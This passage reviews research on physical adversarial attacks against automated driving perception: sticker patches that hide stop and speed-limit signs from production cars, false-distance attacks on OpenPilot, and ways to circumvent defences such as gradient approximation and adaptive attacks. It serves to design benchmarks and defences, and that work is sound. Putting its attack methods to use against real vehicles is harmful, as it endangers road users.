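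Patches computed in one CO3D scene had almost no effect on the same kind of object in another scene. The researchers take this as evidence that attacks depend on the scene. The result may equally be due to their use of a single view, since REAP computed its patches from up to 50 photographs and those patches worked on many different signs.

An attacker could also use a reconstruction to design the attack. In *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues compute camouflage meant to work from many viewpoints. AdvScene covers only flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it would need a different embedding method to test such camouflage or a patch on a moving truck.

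AdvScene, a preprint from one group, runs a detector on each image separately. It does not combine detections over time or use lidar, and it does not simulate driving, so a missed sign cannot change the car's speed. Other reconstruction tools do simulate driving. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reconstructs nuScenes and PandaSet scenes in which a driving model chooses the path, the surrounding vehicles react, and the software renders the next camera images to match. *Cam2Sim* (2026) used a research vehicle's recording of a 450-metre street in Munich to compare the real drive with a CARLA version and a version with Gaussian-splatting images. Adding a patch to such a test could show whether the car misses the sign for long enough to drive past it.

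## Attacks on the traffic sign systems of production cars

Many new cars have a camera-based system that shows the driver the current speed limit or warns of a stop sign. Because the designs of these systems are secret, outsiders can only test them by putting up an altered sign, driving past it and watching the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They found only two earlier papers that had tested printed sign attacks on a production car, each using a single car model.

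### The tests on four cars

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and reveal only that the four are among these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

The group chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests:

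- RP2, the algorithm behind the first stop-sign stickers, in its 2018 version for detectors.
- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing*.
- FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which also reports success against one unnamed production car.

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang's group rebuilt them. Under the original test conditions, its versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, while its version of SIB succeeded more often than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). The group computed each attack on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which produced six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign.

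The test drives took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need to see a stop sign before the car passes it, but a speed limit only as the car passes, because these cars don't display a new limit until then.

All the cars recognised the clean signs on every drive. The table gives the results for the altered signs, with three drives for each pattern.

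| Car | Sign | Patterns tried | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations had an effect, a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to another model (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). FTE, the only one of the three with a reported success on a production car, failed on all four cars.

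The two exceptions, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives. An attacker could rent a C2, try all six patterns and keep one that works. That attacker would defeat one of the five sign functions even though the other four patterns fail. The 6.67% average understates this risk because it implies that the attacker picks a pattern at random.

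Three drives are too few to measure the success rate of a single combination. A pattern that works 60% of the time would still fail all three drives about one time in 16. Together, the 84 failed drives are much stronger evidence, although they involve only four cars and 12 patterns. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, so "at least" is hard to justify.

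### Spatial memorization

While investigating the low success rate, Wang's group noticed that some cars kept displaying a stop sign until they had passed it. The researchers then parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time, even after a minute. The group calls this *spatial memorization*, meaning that the car retains a detected sign until it has passed the place where the sign applies, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. C1 showed no spatial memorization.

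This design makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one, because the car needs to detect a sign only once during the approach to remember it.

Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^m.$$

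If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it for the whole approach with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

### Scoring a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turn this into two metrics that other researchers can calculate without a production car. They divide the distance $d$ over which a detector can see a clean sign into $n$ equal segments, and measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ over the images from each segment. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorize a sign, it has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to do so, or $m/n$ in each segment. The scores for hiding and appearing attacks are

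$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i\big)^{d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_i\big)^{d/(nvt)}.$$

RP2 was designed to attack YOLOv2, and its success rates against that model in six 5-metre segments, from nearest to furthest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. Their average is 56.8%, but their product is 0.0065. SysHA is this product raised to an exponent that depends on the car's speed and memorization time. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and with a memorization time of one second, the exponent is 30/(6 × 13.4 × 1), or 0.37, and SysHA is about 15%. With a memorization time of half a second, SysHA falls to about 2%. The segment from 5 to 10 metres lowers SysHA the most, because the detector still finds the sign in 90% of those images.

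Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true value of $t$, so the published scores average over values from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The table compares these scores with the usual average over images. The transfer results are averages over six other detectors.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per image | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per image | Transfer, SysHA |
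|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE look fairly effective image by image, but they drop to 6.6% and 5.2% even with full access to the model. SIB holds up much better. By this measure, RP2 and FTE do better as transfer attacks than against the models they target. This seems odd, but it could happen if a pattern hides the sign from one or two of the six detectors at every distance and does little against the others.

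Multiplying the rates assumes that the chances are independent, but a patch that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. In the extreme case, all ten chances succeed or fail together, and the 90% attack hides the sign 90% of the time instead of 35%. SysHA therefore probably underestimates hiding attacks, and SysAA probably overestimates appearing attacks.

The choice of metric can change which attack looks stronger. With full access to the model, SIB's hiding attack succeeds on about three times as many images as its appearing attack, but over a whole approach, the appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not cover appearing attacks, which their calculation suggests are easier.

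They also left out attacks that change one sign into another. Memory's effect on these attacks depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with a later one, which nobody has tested. The attacker has to fool the car from far away if it keeps the first reading, but the last few metres matter most if a later reading replaces it.

### Why so few attacks worked

Production cars may be harder to fool than the models in research papers. Much of the difference may also come from the change of measure, since the original 51.6% is measured over single images and the 6.67% over whole approaches. The average transfer SysHA in the table is 12.6%, which is much closer to the result on the cars. Wang's group concludes that spatial memorization may be a major factor.

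The results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well. C1 resisted all six patterns without spatial memorization, and the only function to fail was the stop-sign function of C2, which does memorize stop signs. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps its network or another part of its software. The researchers had no access to either system, so they can't say what protected C1 or why C2 was vulnerable.

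The other explanation is that the attacks were a weak test, because the researchers computed them on two public detectors that may have little in common with the networks in the cars. On C2, RP2 worked when computed on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv5, and the reverse was true of SIB. Since success depends so heavily on the choice of model, the failure of six patterns is only weak evidence that a seventh would fail. The early stop-sign stickers also failed against detectors until Eykholt and colleagues targeted a detector directly.

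The low speed also made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than four seconds at 30. If the car has one chance per second to memorize the sign, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would keep it hidden throughout about one in ten slow approaches and two in three fast ones. The cars might therefore be easier to fool at normal road speeds.

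The tests are good evidence that a patch from the research literature will usually fail on a given production car, but much weaker evidence that the cars are robust, because nobody computed an attack against a car's own network.

### From a missed sign to a traffic violation

A display error does not necessarily cause a driving error, and most researchers have not tested whether it does. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving and found that only 25.4% of the attacks and defences had been tested on a complete driving system, real or simulated. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. In comparable research on drones, every attack study included such a test.

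Shen's group cites an estimate that an attack can succeed on up to 98% of frames and still not affect object tracking. Trackers are built to tolerate missed detections. If a tracker drops a sign only after missing it in 40 consecutive frames, and the misses are independent, an attack that works on 98% of frames has a 45% chance ($0.98^{40}$) of succeeding in any particular run of 40.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this step with stop signs. They printed full-size signs carrying RP2, SIB or FTE patterns, put them beside a road, and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They used the videos to measure how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance. Then they ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

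Detectors missed up to 71.2% of the altered signs, but none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The tracker always picked up the sign early enough for the car to stop. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

The 71.2% figure for RP2 against YOLOv2 also exaggerates the effect of the patch. YOLOv2 could not detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. It missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time on average over the same distances, so the patch added less than five percentage points. The SysHA example above uses the same RP2 measurements, and its average was 56.8% with the patch and would have been 49.6% without it.

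The group then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. The existing methods computed patches for a range of sign sizes, giving each size equal weight. But a sign's width in pixels, $w$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records

$$N(w)\propto\frac{1}{w^2}$$

frames at widths near $w$. It sees the sign at around 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as at around 60. The new method, *SysAdv*, weights the sizes accordingly. It also ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop, and those at which the detector can't see a clean sign anyway.

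With these changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 72% of runs, averaged over six combinations of attack and speed, compared with none before. FTE against YOLOv5 always succeeded at 35 miles per hour but only 10% of the time at 25, even after an extra adjustment. However, with other tracker settings and gentler braking, the unmodified FTE attack also caused violations in up to half of the runs.

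These were white-box attacks on a simulated car. Deleting detections at random also scatters the misses more evenly than a real patch would, and a real patch is more likely to cause the long runs of misses that make a tracker drop a sign. The tests on production cars did not include SysAdv, because nobody had shown that it transfers to other models. This omission is another reason to treat the 6.67% as a result for older attacks.

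Braking distance also reveals a weakness in how the production-car study judged success. In that study's white-box tests, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 99.2% of images at 15 to 20 metres, but in only 56.6% at 5 to 10 metres. A car with this detector would probably notice the stop sign at the last moment. Under the dashboard rule the attack would have failed, although a car travelling at 30 miles per hour could no longer stop in time. (The 2023 study found SIB far weaker at 15 to 20 metres. It used images from the original researchers, while the later one used the group's own reconstruction.)

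### False distances in OpenPilot

Researchers can examine the driver-assistance system OpenPilot much more closely because its code is public. It works with more than 300 car models and controls steering and speed, so an error can directly affect the car's movement, unlike a missing symbol on a dashboard.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead. The attacks digitally altered that car's area of the image in recorded driving videos, not in closed-loop tests. When the car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack made it seem 34.45 metres further away on average, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. At 20 to 40 metres, the average error was 8.43 metres.

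Training the network on a mixture of attacked images reduced the close-range error to 5.84 metres. But the retrained network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres when given images with added random noise. Another defence, which used an image-generating model to repair each frame, reduced the error to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 miles per hour travels 22 to 45 metres.

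In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) study the consequences of such errors. They connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and drove it at 50 miles per hour towards slower traffic. They added errors directly to the network's output instead of rendering patches. The errors were of the size reported for earlier attacks, up to 38 metres for the distance to the car ahead and 3% for the curvature of the path. The experiment therefore shows what happens after an attack has fooled the network, not how often an attack would do so.

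Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly. With an attack and no safety measures, every run ended in one. The table shows the share of runs in which each safety measure prevented an accident. The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds.

| Safety measure | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
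| Emergency braking, using the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

An independent sensor made the biggest difference. Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it used its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it relied on the attacked network. It was much less useful against false curvature, which sends the car out of its lane. A faster driver helped more in those cases, and a driver with a reaction time of one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents alone.

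Adding safety measures did not always help. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver even when the car needed steering. It is less clear why the driver coped better with both errors at once than with either alone. Braking for the car ahead may also have slowed the drift out of the lane. The simulated driver followed fixed rules, however, and a real one might react differently.

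## What an adversarial benchmark for driving must specify

Each of the six approaches above leaves out something that another includes. In the table, "recomputable" means researchers can compute the attack again for a new model.

| Approach | Scene | Attack | Recomputable | Views | Driving response | Physical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered nuScenes and Cityscapes images | Photographed | Digital | Yes | Recorded frames | None | One billboard experiment (Cityscapes) |
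| REAP | Photographed | Rendered | Yes | One per sign | None | 44 pairs of photographs |
| APRICOT | Photographed | Printed | No | 10 to 42 per patch | None | Not needed |
| CARLA-GeAR | Simulated | Rendered | Yes | 50 per situation | None | None of its own |
| AdvScene | Reconstructed | Rendered | Yes | 2,457 per Waymo scene | None | Seven scenes, none from Waymo |
| Production cars | Real | Printed | No | Three approaches per pattern | Dashboard symbol only | Not needed |

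The printed attacks are the most realistic, but researchers can't recompute them for a new model. The other four approaches create the attack in software, so researchers can recompute it, but it is less realistic. A benchmark therefore needs rendered attacks for the main test and some printed ones to check them.

None of the six records what the car does. The closest any comes is recording the symbol shown on a production car's dashboard. Only the production-car tests cover a whole approach to a sign rather than separate images.

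### Eight requirements

These gaps suggest eight rules for anyone designing a benchmark.

1. State the threat model. The rules should say whether the attacker wants to hide an object, create a false one or change its class, and whether the attacker has access to the network. APRICOT counts false objects and REAP counts lost signs, so nobody can compare their success rates.
2. Limit the attack in physical units. A limit in pixels would allow a larger sticker on a more distant sign. The rules should also cover the patch's position and the colours a printer can produce.
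3. Recompute the attack for each model. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, computed ten patches on three image classifiers and added each patch to 5,000 photographs. Those three classifiers gave the intended false label for 26% to 61% of the images, but three other ordinary classifiers did so for only 2% to 11%. The researchers describe such a test as approximate and suitable for a first assessment.
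4. Report clean and attacked scores together, and include an undefended model. A defence can resist patches and still make driving worse, as in CARLA-GeAR, where defences lowered one network's score in situations where the patches had done little harm.
5. Report results by distance, angle and light. In the physical tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, average precision for people rose from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres, because the patches lost effect. They also lost effect in brighter light. A single average would depend on how many photographs the experimenters took in each condition.
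6. Test whole approaches as well as single frames. Some cars need to detect a sign only once to remember it. Publishing the result for every frame would let other researchers apply their own assumptions about tracking and memory.
7. Measure an outcome on the road, such as running a stop sign, leaving the lane or hitting something. In one simulation, altered signs that detectors often missed never made the car run a stop sign.
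8. Print and photograph a random sample of the attacks. Researchers should run the detector on both the rendered and printed versions, since similar pixel values do not guarantee similar detections.

The fifth requirement should include camera noise, which is stronger in dim light. *The Unseen Adversaries* reports tests of the ImageNet-Patch patches on noisy images. One type of noise raised the rate at which classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label from 46% to 78% for ResNet-18, one of the three classifiers used to compute the patches, and from 4.5% to 31% for MobileNet-V2, which was not used to compute them. Noise alone would rarely produce that particular label, so the noise seems to make the patches more effective, an effect that testing patches and corruptions separately would miss.

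### Adaptive attacks

If a model has a defence, the evaluator has to design an attack to get around it, because a capable attacker will find out how the defence works and do the same. Recomputing a standard attack is not enough. Many defences looked strong only because their inventors had not tested them against attacks designed to defeat them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient that attack algorithms follow. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to the image usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an algorithm like PGD makes no progress. The network still gets some altered images wrong, but the algorithm can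 no longer find them.

The researchers got around such defences by approximating the gradient. Let $g$ be the step that cleans up the image and $f$ the network. If $g(x)$ stays close to $x$, the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attack still runs the complete defence on each image and ignores the clean-up step only when calculating the gradient. Against defences that use random changes, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

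Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing defences. Adaptive tests then became standard practice, but they were often poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 defences they re-examined, almost all of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive test. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

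Tramèr's group began by reading each paper and its code to find the component the defence depended on. They then wrote a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success, ran the attack, studied why it failed and tried again. Their final attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. To get past defences that flag suspicious images, they sometimes altered the attacked image until the network's internal activity matched its activity on an ordinary image from another class. No single method worked on all 13 defences, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

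The same reasoning applies to a driving defence that finds patches and blacks them out. An adaptive attacker would include the patch finder when computing the patch, and search for a pattern that both hides the sign and evades the finder. CARLA-GeAR's tests did not include such attacks.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is too weak:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
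- A transfer attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger limit does not increase the success rate.

Two of these signs appeared in the nuScenes experiments. A patch transferred from another model harmed BEVDet more than a patch made for BEVDet itself, and FGSM became weaker against DETR3D when the perturbation limit was raised. A benchmark could check for these signs automatically and mark doubtful scores.

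### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and expertise, so researchers also developed a standard test for image classifiers, called AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents this test, which runs four attacks in turn. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

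Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point found so far. One uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's output scores. With the usual loss, multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can make the computed gradient vanish without changing any of the classifier's answers. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients.

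Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In almost every case, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and the largest allowed change to a pixel, which is 8 on the 0–255 scale for its sets of small photographs. The organisers evaluate each entry themselves and try adaptive attacks if AutoAttack flags that its result may be unreliable. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found. On photographs in ten classes, the leading entry in the paper had a clean accuracy of 92.23%, which fell to 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known combination of attacks.

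RobustBench lists only models designed to be robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary models and finds that the latest robust models are substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, especially on harder datasets. A driving leaderboard should include ordinary models from the start, because most signs a car passes are unaltered.

Fixed limits, independent evaluation and a column for the best known attack would work equally well for driving. AutoAttack itself would not, because it makes a separate faint change to each whole image and is designed for models that give each image a single label. A driving version would need several patch algorithms with the same size limit, and each patch would have to work across many frames. One algorithm is not enough, because in REAP's tests a version of RP2 beat the benchmark's main attack against one detector.

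The benchmark should report the worst result as well as the average. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the defences PAD and NutNet had almost the same average precision for people across all attacks and detectors, 76.1% and 76.5%, but in their worst combinations of attack and detector, PAD scored 41.0% and NutNet 55.8%.

RobustBench's entry rules would be harder to adopt. The rules exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization process that runs on each new image, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. A complete driving system would often break these rules, for example by tracking objects with fixed thresholds. Some patch defences also use random components, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that complex or random defences resisted adaptive attacks relatively well. Those defences may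 be more robust, or the attacks may have had trouble with the randomness. One solution would be to use a standard test for separate perception models and an open competition of adaptive attacks for complete systems.

### Where proofs could replace attacks

Attacks can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. If $A_{\text{cert}}$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, and $A_{\text{attack}}$ is its accuracy under the attacks tried, the true worst-case accuracy lies between them:

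$$A_{\text{cert}}\le A_{\text{worst}}\le A_{\text{attack}}.$$

Croce and colleagues left certificates out of RobustBench because they often greatly underestimate robustness. A model with 40% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack could have a true worst-case accuracy anywhere in between.

Defences against patches are easier to certify than defences against changes to the whole image, because a mask can cover a patch. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, masks the image twice. In simplified form, the designer chooses a set of masks such that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. The system accepts a label only if, under some first mask, the classifier gives that label whichever mask is added second.

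If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can change the accepted label. Once the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the image is clean, so the classifier gives the correct label under every second mask and that label is accepted. If a first mask leaves part of the patch visible and the classifier gives a false label, a second mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the false one is rejected. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs to check for each image, which takes a lot of computation.

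This method suits a sign classifier because a sticker of fixed size covers about the same share of a sign at any distance, so the same masks could work on every cropped and rescaled image. The proof would replace testing with attacks for the classifier, but it would not cover the detector that finds and crops the sign. Certified defences for detectors, including DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, also need limits on the number and size of patches to be set in advance.

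An attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", whose changes exceed the certified limit but are still hard for people to see. The altered image can receive a certificate for the wrong label. A sign classifier certified against one 25-centimetre patch could also fail against two patches or a projected light, so a benchmark would need to test attacks outside the proof's limits.

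### How many trials are enough

In the tests on production cars, two of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern hid the sign. The observed rate is 6.67%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{30}{k}p^k(1-p)^{30-k}=0.025.$$

This gives about 22%. The lower end, at which two or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, is about 1%.

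Even this wide interval treats the 30 combinations as independent, although the experimenters used only 12 patterns and four cars. The three drives with each of the two successful patterns all had the same result, so counting all 90 drives separately, with six successes, would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 2.5% to 14%. If the main question is what share of car models are vulnerable, the sample is one vulnerable car out of four, and the interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

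Images of the same patch raise the same problem. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. CARLA-GeAR has ten situations with 50 test images each for every attack. If the correlation within a situation were 0.5, those 500 images would be worth about 20 independent ones.

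A run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about $3/n$. Thirty consecutive failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

An attacker would choose the most successful pattern, but in a small test that pattern's success may be partly luck. Researchers could select the pattern using one set of drives and measure its success rate in another.

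### Whether a patch must look natural

Some researchers argue that a realistic attack has to look natural, because people would notice and remove a strange pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty emphasised that their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those included no experiment to support the claim.

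The group then built the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset, which has 2,688 CARLA images of vehicles. Some vehicles are clean, some have ordinary painted designs, and the rest carry one of five published attacks. The 126 participants each viewed a selection of the images, for 2.5 seconds per image, and rated how natural they were on a five-point scale. Clean vehicles averaged 3.93, while the most natural attack averaged 2.77.

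Viewing conditions could also raise the naturalness ratings by up to 35%. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles. Researchers could therefore make their attack seem more natural by choosing a favourable view. The participants were also young people recruited on a campus who examined vehicles on a screen, so their ratings do not show whether a passing driver would notice a patch on a sign.

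Naturalness is better reported as a separate result, alongside the success rates of unrestricted patches, than made a requirement. Requiring it reduces the set of changes available to the attacker, so the measured worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or rise. The model could then look safer, even though a garish patch might work for hours before anyone removed it. The length of time an altered sign stays up would measure stealth more directly than a naturalness rating.

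### One score or several

Combining everything into one score would make it easy to rank models, but it would also hide important weaknesses. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, propose such a score for defences:

$$\text{AS-ADS}=\frac{R+A+I+E}{4}\times 5.$$

The four ratings, each from 0 to 1, are for real-time response ($R$), adaptability to new attacks ($A$), interpretability ($I$) and efficiency ($E$). The reviewers assign them by judgement, using each paper's findings and a written guide. None is a measurement of accuracy under attack. A defence with no adaptability but full marks for everything else would still score 3.75 out of 5 before rounding.

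Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rated 30 defences and gave only one a 5, a score that requires full marks for real-time response. That defence appears to be PAD, which took about 30 seconds per image in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They do say that a 5 does not mean perfection, and they recommend that future work report running times on standard datasets.

Even a score made only from measurements would need a weight for attacks. Suppose model A misses 4% of clean signs and 50% of attacked ones, while model B misses 5% and 10%. If a share $q$ of all signs is under attack, A misses $4+46q$ percent overall and B misses $5+5q$ percent. B misses fewer signs overall only if $q$ is above about 2.4%. Nobody knows the true share, and an attacker can choose the signs where a miss would be most dangerous. A benchmark would be more useful if it set a minimum clean accuracy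 and published each model's attacked scores separately, including the worst.

### The framework proposed in 2026

Gupta and Passerone outline a framework that covers many of these requirements. They suggest using KITTI, BDD100K, nuScenes and Waymo, together with simulators such as CARLA. They want researchers to report accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked data, attack success rates, and closed-loop results such as collisions and emergency braking. The protocol would specify the attacker's knowledge and access, the defences under test, the random seeds, the number of trials and the statistical analysis. Researchers would also report processing time, which would show whether a defence is too slow for driving, as one that takes 30 seconds per image would be.

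The framework has important gaps. It includes a "perturbation budget" but does not require physical units, and it breaks results down by weather, lighting and visibility but not by distance or viewing angle. It omits adaptive attacks and checks with printed patches. One of its suggested metrics, the nuScenes detection score, falls relatively little when a patch hides objects. None of the four datasets it names is a specialised traffic-sign collection.

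The paper does not test the framework, which lists what researchers should specify but leaves most of the values open. Two laboratories could therefore follow it and still produce results that can't be compared. RobustBench avoided this problem by setting exact limits, and a driving benchmark could do the same. For example, it could allow one printed patch, up to 25 centimetres square, anywhere on the face of a sign, and test it as a car approaches at 50 kilometres an hour, from 50 metres away until the car passes the sign.

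## Why real-world adversarial test sets for driving are scarce

A driving benchmark needs printed attacks, and very few exist. In their study of production cars, Wang and colleagues list only six earlier works, from 2017 to 2024, that used a printed patch or poster to hide or fake a traffic sign. Money and organisation could remove several of the obstacles, but they cannot supply recordings of attacks that nobody has carried out, or make a printed patch adapt to a detector released after it.

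### The cost of taking the pictures

Suppose a team wants to test ten printed patches at five distances and five angles, in four kinds of light and with three cameras. It needs 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 3,000 photographs, plus 300 of the sign without a patch and 300 for each random pattern it uses as a control.

That is roughly three times the size of APRICOT, which took 20 volunteers a summer to collect, or of AdvT-shirt-1K, which took six months, including revisions to the attack. Both collections have far fewer than 300 photographs per patch, and the median in APRICOT is 15.

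Braunegg and colleagues say that physical datasets cost much more to make than digital ones. Hingun and colleagues call real-world experiments "very expensive" and impractical on a large scale, and think the difficulty of measuring the threat has partly stalled research on patches. These objections are convincing for a collection the size of REAP, which has more than 14,000 signs, but less so for a set of 3,000 photographs. Three cameras can record side by side, and a car that drives up to a sign passes through all five distances. If five lines of approach replace the five fixed angles, the test takes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 drives, or about 33 hours at ten minutes each, including the time to change the patch. Waiting for the right light would probably take longer than the driving.

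The harder problem is the small number of patches. If the correlation is 0.5, then by the previous section's formula for grouped images, 3,000 photographs of ten patches are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones, while 3,000 photographs of 100 patches are equivalent to about 190. A team with a small budget should therefore print more patches and photograph each one less often, unless it wants to map the conditions under which a particular patch works.

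### Safety and the law

Altering an official traffic sign is an offence in many countries, and a patch that fools a test car could also fool other passing cars. Researchers therefore tend to print their own signs and put them up where they can control the traffic. Wang's group drove on the roof of a parking structure, and other researchers have used small robot cars indoors. Chi and colleagues point out that simulators and open-source driving software cost less than buying a car such as a Tesla and allow more trials, so researchers are strongly tempted to skip the physical test.

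A car park is also usually too short for tests at normal road speeds. Testing the last 50 metres of an approach at 50 km/h needs a straight of nearly 120 metres, if the car accelerates at 2 m/s² beforehand and brakes at 5 m/s² afterwards. A test track is long enough, but it lacks the shopfronts, parked cars and trees that surround signs in a town.

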